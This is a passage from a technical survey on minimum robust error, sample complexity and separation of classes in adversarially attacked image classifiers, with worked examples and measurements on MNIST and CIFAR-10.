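A truncated hypergraph keeps only hyperedges with at most m examples. Dropping constraints can only raise the highest possible accuracy, so the minimum error computed from the truncated hypergraph is still a lower bound on the error in the original task. It is also the exact minimum for an easier task, in which the attacker must give the classifier a list of m classes that includes the true one. If examples from three animal classes share a point and m is 2, the classifier might learn that the input is either a cat or a dog, and the minimum error falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

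García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, limit how much truncation can lose. If the best attack puts a total weight of W_k on groups of k examples, then keeping only groups of up to m examples lowers the bound by at most

Σ over k > m of (k/m − 1) × W_k

The reason is that replacing a triple of weight w with its three pairs, each of weight w/2, keeps every example's total weight the same but raises the sum over groups from w to 1.5w. For three equally weighted animals with a common point, w is 1/3 and the formula allows a loss of 1/6, which is exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

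Another lower bound combines the results of two-class problems. For each pair of classes i and j, let a_ij be the minimum robust error on those two classes alone, which the two-class theorem gives. The combined bound is the largest value of

Σ Pr(class i) × a_ij × s_ij

where s is a symmetric table of non-negative numbers whose rows each add up to 1. Here s_ij is the probability that an attacker who has seen the label i tells the classifier that the class is either i or j. The attacker must choose this pair before seeing the particular example, which can make the bound much too low.

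For example, suppose there are two cats, two dogs and two birds. One cat conflicts with one dog, the other cat with one bird, and the remaining dog with the remaining bird. The three conflicts share no examples, so the minimum robust error is 3/6. But each two-class problem has four examples and one conflict, so every a_ij is 1/4 and the combined bound is only 1/4.

The Caro-Wei theorem gives an upper bound on the minimum robust error. It states that a graph contains a set of at least Σ 1/(d_v + 1) points with no lines between them, where d_v is the number of lines at point v. The proof puts the points in random order and keeps each one that comes before all its neighbours. In the conflict graph, a deterministic classifier can be robustly right about every example in such a set.

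In the hub dataset, where three a's conflict with the same b and one further pair conflicts, the sum is 4.75 out of 8. The minimum robust error is therefore at most 41%; its true value is 25%. Dai and colleagues improve the bound by using the solution of the program with pair constraints to make some examples more likely to come early. For the hub dataset, a solution with only zeros and ones already marks the best conflict-free set, so the improved bound is exactly 25%.

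They report these running times for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4.

| Method | Type of bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Lower | 188 seconds |
| Hyperedges of up to three examples | Lower | 2.9 hours |
| Hyperedges of up to four examples | Lower | Over a day, unfinished |
| Combined two-class bounds | Lower | 328 seconds |
| Caro-Wei | Upper | 192 seconds |

On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the truncated bounds were close to the Caro-Wei bound at small budgets, while the combined two-class bound was much looser. In separate tests with 100 images from each of ten classes, García Trillos and colleagues found that pairs and triples gave nearly identical results when the minimum robust error was below 0.3.

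Adding constraints on triples often changes the optimal value little because they matter only for certain triples. The program with only pair constraints always has an optimal solution in which every q_v is 0, 1/2 or 1. In such a solution, the values of three examples with a common point can sum to more than their joint limit of 1 only if all three are 1/2. Dai and colleagues found many values near 1/2 on MNIST at larger budgets, but few of those examples belonged to triples with a common point.

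### The transport formulation

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, reach the same minimum through optimal transport, and their theorem also covers continuous distributions. Let μ_i be the probability that class i places on each part of the input space, so that the total over all classes is 1. The attacker moves each μ_i to a new distribution μ̃_i without moving any of it further than ε. At each point, the best classifier then predicts whichever class has the most probability there. Its accuracy is the total amount of the smallest λ that is at least as large as every μ̃_i:

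highest robust accuracy = min over attacks and λ of total(λ), subject to μ̃_i ≤ λ for every class i

The attacker therefore tries to move examples from different classes to the same point. If the attacker can move three equally weighted examples to one point, λ needs a mass of only 1/3 there. If each pair can meet at a point but all three cannot, λ needs a mass of 1/6 at each of three points, or 1/2 in total.

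The paper calls this a generalized barycenter problem and proves that it is equivalent to a multimarginal transport problem, which couples several distributions instead of two. With K classes, the attacker's task reduces to dividing the data into groups of at most K examples and bringing each group together. A dummy element fills the empty places in smaller groups. Solving the transport problem and its dual gives an optimal attack and an optimal classifier. The theorem also covers attackers who incur a penalty that depends on the distance moved, instead of having a fixed budget.

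An attacker sometimes does better with smaller groups than with the largest possible ones. Suppose a cat, a dog and a bird can all be perturbed to the same point, and each also conflicts with one other example that has no further conflicts. If the attacker groups the three animals together, the other three examples are not attacked, and the classifier can get four of the six right. If the attacker instead pairs each animal with its other conflicting example, the classifier gets only three right.

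The 2024 paper shows that, for a finite dataset, the transport problem becomes a linear program over groups of examples that share a point. This program is the same as the dual program on the conflict hypergraph, except that the weights of the groups containing each example must add up to exactly p_v. The optimal value is the same because the attacker can remove any excess weight on an example by using smaller groups.

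General multimarginal problems are NP-hard, and García Trillos and colleagues warn that standard algorithms can become too slow beyond four classes. The 2024 paper builds the groups step by step. It combines two groups of k − 1 examples if they have k − 2 in common, then checks whether the resulting k examples share a point. With a small budget, few large groups pass the check. The resulting program can be solved with a linear solver or a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds an entropy term to make the problem easier and then repeatedly adjusts the weights. The entropy term makes the answer approximate, but reducing the term reduces the error. With groups of at most m examples and n examples per class, the work grows at worst roughly as n^m instead of n^K.

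### Cross-entropy and other losses

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, so the lowest possible error doesn't tell us how low their training loss could go. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, answer this for two classes. They keep the constraints q_u + q_v ≤ 1 from the conflict graph and change only the objective:

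minimum robust cross-entropy = min over q of Σ −p_v log q_v

The classifier that minimizes robust cross-entropy can be quite different from the one that minimizes robust error. In the hub dataset, error is lowest when b1, which conflicts with three a's, has a q of 0, but this makes the cross-entropy infinite. Cross-entropy is lowest when each of the three a's has a q of 3/4 and b1 has a q of 1/4. In the separate conflict between a4 and b4, each has a q of 1/2. The minimum robust cross-entropy is then about 0.45, using natural logarithms. In the couples dataset, which has four separate conflicts, every q is 1/2 and the minimum is log 2, or about 0.69.

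The objective is convex, so general solvers can find the minimum, but they are slow on real datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues use an algorithm that starts by setting q for each example to the frequency of its class. A linear program then either confirms this guess or divides the examples into those that need a higher q and those that need a lower one. The algorithm repeats this on each part, and takes tens of seconds on benchmark datasets. In information theory, the solution is known as graph entropy and is the answer to a coding problem.

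García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend the approach to any number of classes and to a broad range of convex losses. Their main theorem replaces the search over classifiers with a search over an amount of loss u_i(x) for each example x of class i (the paper writes this as −φ_i). The minimum robust loss is the smallest possible average of u. For every group A of examples with different labels, and for all proportions m_i that add up to 1, u must satisfy

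Σ m_i u_i(x_i) ≥ ℓ_A(m) − c_A(m)

Here ℓ_A(m) is the lowest expected loss at a point where the classes occur in proportions m, and c_A(m) is the lowest cost of moving the examples to a single point in those proportions. The loss assigned to a group must therefore be at least what an attacker could gain by moving its members to a single point.

For an attacker with a fixed budget, the cost is zero if the attacker can move all the examples with positive proportions to the same point, and infinite otherwise. For cross-entropy, the theorem then simplifies to the 2021 objective with the constraints of the conflict hypergraph. Three equally weighted examples have a minimum robust cross-entropy of log 2 (0.69) if their reachable regions overlap only in pairs, and log 3 (1.10) if all three regions share a point.

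The same constraints work for a family of losses that runs from the 0-1 loss to cross-entropy. If t is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

(1 − t^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0 this is 1 − t, the expected 0-1 loss of a randomised classifier, and as α approaches 1 it becomes −log t, the cross-entropy loss. The loss increases with α, so a lower bound for the 0-1 loss is also valid for cross-entropy, but usually too low. In the hub dataset, that bound would be 0.25 instead of 0.45.

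If the attacker incurs a penalty of distance/τ for each move and has no fixed budget, the scores of the best cross-entropy classifier have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/τ. Deng and Mu's theorem assumes smooth networks, but here the smoothness follows from the penalty.

García Trillos and García Trillos computed these bounds for 60 synthetic points in three classes and for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. On the synthetic data, the minimum loss rose with the budget until the classes became indistinguishable, when it reached 2/3 for the 0-1 loss and 1.10 for cross-entropy. On MNIST, using triples as well as pairs gave higher bounds, but made little difference at small budgets. The curves for ℓ∞ rose in steps because distances between images cluster around certain values. The solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ budgets, where the paper suggests using values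 of α below 1, which still give valid bounds.

It also cites a 2025 algorithm by M. Penka that uses column generation, which starts with a small selection of groups and adds others only when they would improve the solution. This avoids listing every group in advance.

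## What closeness within a class affects

Two examples of the same class never conflict, however close they are. If an attacker can turn images of two cats into the same image, a classifier that labels this image a cat is right about both, so no edge joins them in the conflict graph. Two examples of the same class also can't form an ambiguous pair, despite the word "intra-class" in Deng and Mu's supplement. Closeness within a class does affect how much data a learner needs to find a robust classifier.

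Distances within a class can affect the minimum robust error only by changing which examples of different classes conflict. In the couples dataset, each of the four a's conflicts with its own b, and the minimum is 4/8. If we move the couples thousands of units apart, the distances within each class grow but the minimum stays at 4/8. If we instead put all four a's at position 0, they conflict only with b1, so the other three b's have no conflicts and the minimum falls to 1/8. Packing examples together can also raise the minimum if it creates new conflicts with examples of another class.

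### The covering argument

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the closest training example of the correct class is at distance s from a new example, and the closest one of any other class is at distance t. An attacker with budget ε can raise the first distance to at most s + ε and lower the second to at least t − ε. The classifier is therefore robustly right whenever

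s + 2ε < t

With s = 0.1 and t = 0.5, this holds for every budget below 0.2. At a budget of 0.15, the correct class is still within 0.25 and the others are at least 0.35 away. With s = 0.4 and the same t, the budget has to stay below 0.05. As s shrinks to zero, the limit approaches t/2, the budget at which the new example and the nearest example from another class start to conflict. The distance between classes therefore limits the budget that any classifier could withstand, and the nearest-neighbour rule gets closer to that limit when same-class training examples are denser.

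Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, use a stricter condition. They call data aligned if any two examples of the same class are closer together than any two examples of different classes. Alignment makes the nearest-neighbour rule accurate, but it is much stricter than necessary because it limits the distance to the farthest example of the class. Two long parallel lines of examples, one for each class, are not aligned, yet the rule classifies them perfectly if the training examples along each line are dense enough.

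Real images are far from aligned. In each of the five datasets that Park and colleagues measured, some images of the same class are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, the largest possible. Nearest neighbour on raw pixels had error rates of 21.08% on MNIST, 81.77% on CIFAR-10 and 95.47% on CIFAR-100. The paper's table labels these figures as accuracy, but that must be a mistake, since the text describes a high error rate and no such simple method gets 95% of CIFAR-100 right.

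Park and colleagues dispute Yang and colleagues' argument and conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the input space, but their evidence doesn't support this. The robust classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof assigns an input to the class whose nearest possible example is closest, whether or not that example is in the training set. It works for any separated classes, however spread out each one is. Yang and colleagues point out that it coincides with the nearest-neighbour classifier only with unlimited data. The poor results on raw pixels therefore show a shortage of nearby training examples, and a robust classifier may still exist.

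A network can also learn features that place same-class inputs closer together than they are in pixel space. Park and colleagues train for this directly, using images attacked to pull the features of a class apart. They report higher robust accuracy than earlier methods of this type, and drops in ordinary accuracy of 1.86% on CIFAR-10 and 8.91% on CIFAR-100.

### How many examples it takes to cover the data

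Prach and Lampert use the covering argument to derive a sample size. They assume that every input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1 and that some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ budget of w, so examples of different classes are at least 2w apart. They divide the input space into ⌈1/w⌉^d boxes with sides of length w. If a training example falls into the same box as a new example, the two are within w of each other and must have the same label. With s = w and t = 2w, the nearest-neighbour rule is robust at budgets up to about w/2.

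It remains to bound the chance that a new example lands in a box without a training example. For a box with probability p, this chance is p(1 − p)^n after n training examples, which is never more than 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Adding this up over all the boxes gives at most ⌈1/w⌉^d/(en). So with

n ≥ 37 × ⌈1/w⌉^d

training examples, the average robust accuracy is at least 99%. For w = 0.1 that is 3,700 examples in two dimensions and 370 billion in ten. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the formula gives 37 × 16^3072, a number with about 3,700 digits.

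Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so this figure is far too pessimistic. Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour falls as the dataset grows, and found the rate expected of data with about 28 dimensions. At that rate, halving the distance would still take about 270 million (2^28) times as many images. They estimate that reducing the distance to about 1 would take more than 10^31 images.

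Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, also let the sample size depend on the dimension k of the surface on which a class lies. They compare the nearest-neighbour rule with a model of adversarial training that is guaranteed to be right only inside a ball around each training example. The ball's radius is half the distance between the classes. If the classes are 2 apart and the budget is 0.5, nearest neighbour needs a training example within 1 of every point of the class, and the ball-based learner needs one within 0.5.

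This difference grows exponentially with k. For two flat, parallel classes, the ball-based learner needs (2/√(1 + ε))^k times as many examples, or about 135 times as many when k = 10 and ε = 0.5. It needs more because balls around the training examples can cover a class completely while covering almost none of the space around it. For a flat two-dimensional class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies that balls on a grid just dense enough to cover the class fill at most 0.1% of the region within one ball radius of it. A learner could then classify every unaltered input correctly but have no guarantee on nearly all the altered ones. Actual networks do not behave arbitrarily outside these balls, so the comparison exaggerates how badly adversarial training does.

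### A problem in which nearby examples are no help

Sometimes every learner needs exponentially many training examples. Prach and Lampert prove this with the earlier problem in which one tiny feature reveals the label and the large features determine it through an arbitrary rule. The large features are d − 1 coin flips, each +1 or −1, so they place each example at one of the 2^(d−1) corners of a hypercube. The rule assigns each corner a random label.

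Different corners are at least 2 apart, so a robust classifier exists for any budget below 1. But a corner's neighbours are as likely to have the other label as the same one. Once an attacker has set the tiny feature to zero, a learner can do no better than guess at any corner that was missing from its training data. With n training examples, the average robust error is therefore at least

1/2 − n/2^d

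With 23 features, 50,000 training examples are far too few. There are about 4.2 million corners, the training data contain at most 1.2% of them, and the robust error averages at least 49.4%. Together with the nearest-neighbour bound, this shows that a number of examples exponential in the number of features is enough on a bounded domain, and that some problems require exponentially many.

Prach and Lampert found milder signs of the same difficulty in CIFAR-10, although few people would expect image labels to be this arbitrary. They kept only the 16 directions in which the images vary most and the 2,560 in which they vary least. An ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy, compared with 94% on complete images. The certified robust accuracy of a network with a limited Lipschitz constant fell from 62% to 35%. The low-variance directions carry a useful signal that is too faint to survive an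 attack, and the 16 high-variance directions alone generalize poorly.

Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points, even though networks trained on smaller sets made proportionally more passes over them. Extra computation on the same data helped much less. One network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at an ℓ2 budget of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255, but did much worse on test images at every budget. Conflicts among the training images can't explain that gap. Yang and colleagues saw similar gaps with three methods of robust training, and narrowed them for two of these with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

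### Nearest neighbours when labels are uncertain

The covering argument assumes that the classes are separated. Where both labels can occur for the same kind of input, more data can make the nearest-neighbour rule less robust. One version of the rule takes a vote among the k closest training examples. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) prove in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that if k stays fixed while the training set grows, the smallest change that alters this version's prediction shrinks to zero for such inputs.

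If 90% of the examples in a region are cats and the rest are dogs, then with k = 3, the chance that the three examples closest to a given spot are all dogs is one in a thousand. With a large enough training set, thousands of such spots lie within the attacker's budget of any input, so the attacker can find one that is classified as "dog". Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. As the training set grows, ordinary accuracy with k = 1 approaches 82% in this region, while robust accuracy approaches zero for any positive budget.

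Using more votes averages out the stray labels. Wang and colleagues prove that if the number of votes k grows at least as fast as √(d × n × log n), the rule becomes as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier, which always predicts the more likely label. Without the constant factor, that is about 41,000 votes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so the result has little practical use there.

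Their alternative is to prune the training set and then use a single neighbour. The algorithm keeps examples whose labels confidently agree with their surroundings, and removes as few of the others as possible until differently labelled examples are more than a chosen distance apart. Choosing which to remove is a matching problem, as it was for conflicting pairs. Pruning increases t in the covering condition but can also increase s, so it should work best when data are plentiful. At every attack size tested, it beat standard nearest neighbour and two adversarially trained versions on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset and on one with seven physical measurements of abalones. On 2,000 MNIST images with 784 pixels each, it was slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones.

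### When the learner knows more about the answer

Nearest neighbour needs examples everywhere because it assumes almost nothing about the shape of the classes. A linear classifier can extrapolate from distant examples, so it needs much less data, though robustness can still increase the amount needed. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study classes that some flat boundary separates with a margin of exactly the attacker's budget on each side. For every learning method, there is such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least proportional to d/n. A standard method that maximizes the margin has an ordinary error proportional to only 1/n if the data's diameter is a fixed multiple of the margin.

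The extra factor of d arises when the classes leave no margin beyond the budget. A boundary that only has to separate the original examples can tilt slightly in any direction. If it must also keep its full distance from both classes, it cannot tilt, so the learner needs enough examples close to the margin to fix the tilt in every dimension. If the classes leave an additional margin γ beyond the budget, the robust error can be as low as a constant times Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the input space. With Δ = 10γ, this is proportional to 100/n regardless of the dimension.

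A learner also needs less data when it has few possibilities to choose between. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) shows that if the true problem is one of N known possibilities, each with a robust classifier, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough. The hypercube problem is consistent with this result, because it has N = 2^(2^(d−1)) possible rules, so log N is still exponential in d.

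A learner with enough data may still be unable to find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues construct a problem where a modest sample is enough to determine a robust classifier, but any algorithm that uses only statistical averages of the data needs exponentially many steps to find one. Most common learning methods, including gradient descent, work this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats computation as a source of difficulty, along with geometry and sample size.

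### Recent bounds on the sample size

Until 2026, the general bounds were discouraging. As *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes, the known sample sizes for robust learning were exponential in the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which we can call v here. Montasser's majority vote reduced this to linear growth in August 2026, for classes that contain a perfectly robust classifier. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same result independently and extended it to all classes of finite VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − η, their method's robust error is at most

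R* + K × ( √(R* × (v + log(1/η))/n) + (v + log(1/η))/n )

where R* is the lowest robust error in the class and K is a constant. Up to constants, this is also the best possible bound for ordinary learning, so robustness adds nothing to the worst-case sample size, whatever alterations the attacker may make.

When R* is zero, this method also takes a majority vote. It trains one classifier on each possible subset of the training data, and each classifier makes no robust errors on its own subset. If the vote fails on an example left out of the training data, some altered version of that example must fool at least half of the classifiers trained without it, while every classifier trained with it labels that version correctly. Each classifier's mistakes therefore show which examples were missing from its subset. A class with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns of mistakes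 for this to happen often, and Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the vote fails on at most 60v left-out examples, however large the dataset is. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, the expected robust error is at most 1%. Voting over all subsets is impractical, but a random selection of them suffices. Whether the idea improves adversarially trained networks is an open question.

The result is compatible with the hypercube problem because it compares robust and ordinary learning within the same class. An ordinary learner can solve that problem with a single classifier that uses the tiny feature. A robust learner needs a class that can label all the corners in every possible way. With 23 features, such a class has a VC dimension of at least 4.2 million. Requiring robustness doesn't make a fixed class harder to learn, but it may force the learner to use a far larger class. The linear result is also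 compatible, since the ordinary learner there benefits from a wide margin, which the worst-case bound doesn't take into account.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's formula also separates the two difficulties. Conflicts between classes affect R*, which can't be lower than the minimum robust error and which more data doesn't reduce. The rest of the bound is the additional error from learning from a finite sample, and it shrinks as n grows. Either difficulty can occur without the other. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* mentions an attacker who can turn any input into any other, which makes even a class of infinite VC dimension trivial to learn. With two equally common classes, every example then conflicts with every example of the other class, so the minimum robust error is 50%, and a learner reaches it by always giving the same answer. In the hypercube problem, by contrast,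 enough data would eliminate the error.

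## How often conflicting pairs occur in real data

The most widely used image datasets contain almost no conflicting pairs at the usual perturbation budgets. The few exceptions are very noisy images or duplicates with different labels. Conflicts become common only at much larger budgets, and networks often fail well below those. Some researchers have nevertheless derived limits on robust accuracy for the same datasets, using estimated probability densities or human disagreement about labels.

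### Separation in four image collections

Yang and colleagues measured separation, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, in the ℓ∞ norm. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of a larger photograph collection). For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. Two images conflict when they are at most twice the budget apart, so the last column below is half the training separation.

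| Dataset | Usual budget | Separation within training set | Separation of test from training images | Budget at which conflicts begin in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) would have to more than triple before any two training images conflicted. SVHN has the smallest margin, and its budget would still have to grow by half.

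The separations exclude a few bad examples. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Duplicates with different labels conflict even at a budget of zero, so every classifier gets at least one of each pair wrong. These errors are far too rare to explain the robust error of trained networks.

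### A smooth classifier for separated data

Theorem 4.2 in the same paper shows what separation guarantees. Suppose that examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest example of class i) / r

and predict the class with the smallest f_i. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much. Each f_i therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.
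2. At an example of class y, f_y is 0 and every other f_i is at least 2.
3. An attacker with budget r can raise f_y to at most 1 and lower the others to at least 1, so class y still has the smallest value.

The last step allows a tie when two differently labelled examples are exactly 2r apart, because the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The separation must therefore be strictly greater than 2r for the classifier to have no robust error at budget r.

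On the CIFAR-10 training images, we can set r to 0.106. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise f_y only to about 0.3, while the values for the other classes stay above 1.7. So a classifier can be perfectly robust to this attacker on these images without changing abruptly anywhere near them.

Ordinary networks come fairly close to perfect accuracy under attack on their training images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 43.51% of the test images. Conflicting pairs can't explain this gap, since test images are no closer to differently labelled training images than differently labelled training images are to each other.

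### Budgets large enough to create conflicts

Bhagoji and colleagues looked for conflicts over a wide range of budgets. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in three datasets. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs at most twice the budget apart, and found the largest matching among them. By their transport theorem, the size of this matching gives the exact minimum robust error on each dataset's 4,000 images. They report similar results for other pairs of classes.

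Under ℓ∞, the minimum robust error was almost always zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until the budget reached 0.5. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so all differently labelled images conflict and the minimum jumps to 50%. On CIFAR-10 the minimum became positive only above 0.2, at least twice the largest budget at which defences of the time had shown any robustness. This threshold is higher than the 0.106 implied by Yang and colleagues' measurements because 4,000 images from two classes contain far fewer close pairs than 50,000 from ten.

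Under ℓ2, the minimum error rose more gradually. Bhagoji and colleagues compared it with the error of adversarially trained networks on the same images and found that the networks' error was higher, with a gap that widened as the budget grew. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is the most surprising case because training failed at the smallest budget even though its classes are further apart in ℓ2 than those of the other two datasets.

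Dai and colleagues used their linear program to extend these measurements to more classes. The table gives the minimum robust error for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 under ℓ2. The full training set has about 6,000 images of each digit.

| Budget (ℓ2) | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
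| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4 | not reported | 40.83% | 39.87% |

Whether conflicting pairs matter depends heavily on the budget. Doubling it from 2 to 4 raises the minimum robust error from a fraction of a percent to about 40%. Conflicts also depend on the classes. Among digits, the pairs 4/9 and 7/9 conflict most at a budget of 3. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, birds and deer conflict most, followed by other pairings of birds, deer and frogs. Closeness in pixel values doesn't follow human ideas of similarity, which might suggest that cats and dogs would be the hardest pair.

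### How far trained networks are from the minimum

The gap between trained networks' robust error and the minimum was larger with three classes than with two. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships, using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes changes in the network's output. At a budget where the minimum robust error was close to zero, the network's error on its training images was still about 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing. Larger networks helped only at a budget of 1, the smallest tested.

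Networks with certified robustness were also far from the minimum. The best ones on a leaderboard that Dai and colleagues consulted in 2023 had these errors:

| Dataset | Budget (ℓ2) | Error of best certified network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 80% |

Dai and colleagues report a minimum robust error of zero in all four cases. The value for MNIST at a budget of 2 must be rounded, since their figure for digits 1, 4 and 7 implies a minimum of at least 0.1% over all ten digits. The difference hardly matters next to an error of 44%.

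Training can therefore fail at large ℓ2 budgets, even on the training images. Where the minimum robust error is close to zero, conflicting pairs can't be the reason. Dai and colleagues suggest that either the networks can't represent a good enough classifier or the optimization doesn't find one.

### Are there ambiguous pairs in CIFAR-10?

Deng and Mu did not count ambiguous pairs, but the same measurements can be used to estimate roughly how many there are. If the minimum robust error on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2 is exactly zero, no two differently labelled training images are within 4 of each other. An ambiguous pair must be less than 1/(2L) apart, whatever the choice of J. For the illustrative Lipschitz constant of 0.19 calculated earlier from Deng and Mu's curvature measurement, that is about 2.6, so CIFAR-10 would have no ambiguous pairs. It could have some only for networks with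 L below 0.125. If the zero is rounded, there might be a few pairs for less smooth networks, but not many.

The typical image is much further from other classes. Dai and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks. On MNIST it ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for 0. At the CIFAR-10 distances, Deng and Mu's ensemble theorem applies to few or none of the images on which they tested their training method, unless the networks are extremely smooth.

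### Adversarial pruning

Where conflicts do occur, adversarial pruning can delete training examples until no conflicts remain, and an ordinary method then learns from the rest. Yang, Rashtchian and two co-authors proposed adversarial pruning in earlier work, and it resembles the pruning that Wang and colleagues used for nearest neighbours.

The hub dataset shows how pruning can achieve the minimum robust error of 25%. Pruning deletes b1 and a4, the two examples that the best classifier does not classify robustly. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the remaining six is robustly correct on all six at a budget of 0.1 and fails only on the deleted two.

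Robi Bhattacharjee and Kamalika Chaudhuri later proved that, under certain conditions, several methods of this kind converge to the lowest possible robust error when trained on pruned data. Neural networks may not benefit in the same way. Dai and colleagues tried a similar idea on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3. They dropped every training example that the best possible classifier could not get right with certainty. The network's error on all the training examples, including the dropped ones, was 64%, compared with 57% without pruning. At the usual budgets, pruning would remove almost nothing from the four datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, so it can't reduce networks' error on them.

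### Why a sample can miss conflicts

None of this rules out conflicts in the full distribution the images came from. If two classes are equally common and every image conflicts with exactly one in a billion images of the other class, all the probability can be paired up in conflicts, so the minimum robust error is 50%. But a sample of 25,000 images per class has only 625 million pairs of differently labelled images, so the expected number of conflicts is about 0.6. More often than not, the sample would contain no conflicts, and its minimum robust error would be zero.

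The MNIST table shows a much milder version of this effect. At a budget of 3, using the full training set instead of 1,000 images per digit raises the minimum from 8.77% to 10.98%. At a budget of 2, the minimum more than doubles, though the smaller sample's 0.20% is only six images.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires the whole distribution to be separated, while they measured only samples. They argue that any close images of different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should still be possible. This is a good argument about benchmarks, but it is weaker for images in general because benchmark images are unusually clean. Yang and colleagues point out that some photographs of dogs probably look like cats, but that such images mostly don't occur in these collections.

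### Limits from estimated densities

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to go beyond the sample by estimating the distribution it was drawn from. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest ordinary error any classifier can reach. It is positive when the same input can have more than one label. For example, a photograph of an animal's back could show either a cat or a dog.

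The method first estimates a probability density for each class from the images. It then spreads each density evenly over the attacker's neighbourhood, which blurs the classes into each other and can only raise the Bayes error. Finally, it adds the blurred probability that lies too close to a class boundary to the remaining overlap elsewhere, and counts the total as error. On Moons, a synthetic dataset whose density is known, the resulting limit on certified robust accuracy is 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the limit is 67.49%, and the best published method had reached 62.84% in 2023.

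The 67.49% limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is hard to reconcile with other measurements. It is meant to apply to any classifier, whether or not its robustness can be certified. Yet the best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a budget four times as large, and its accuracy at 2/255 can't be lower. Either AutoAttack misses many of the network's mistakes or 67.49% is not a true limit.

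A small example favours the second explanation. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, with all the cats at 0 and all the dogs at 0.25, and the budget is 0.1. A boundary at 0.125 gives zero robust error, because the cats can move only up to 0.1 and the dogs only down to 0.15. Zhang and Sun's formula first blurs the classes, spreading the cats evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 and the dogs from 0.15 to 0.35. It then widens both ranges by another 0.1 to find where they overlap, which is from 0.05 to 0.2. A quarter of the probability from the first step lies in that overlap, so the formula gives an unavoidable error of 25%. In effect it counts the budget twice, once when it blurs the classes and again when it requires robustness around the blurred inputs.

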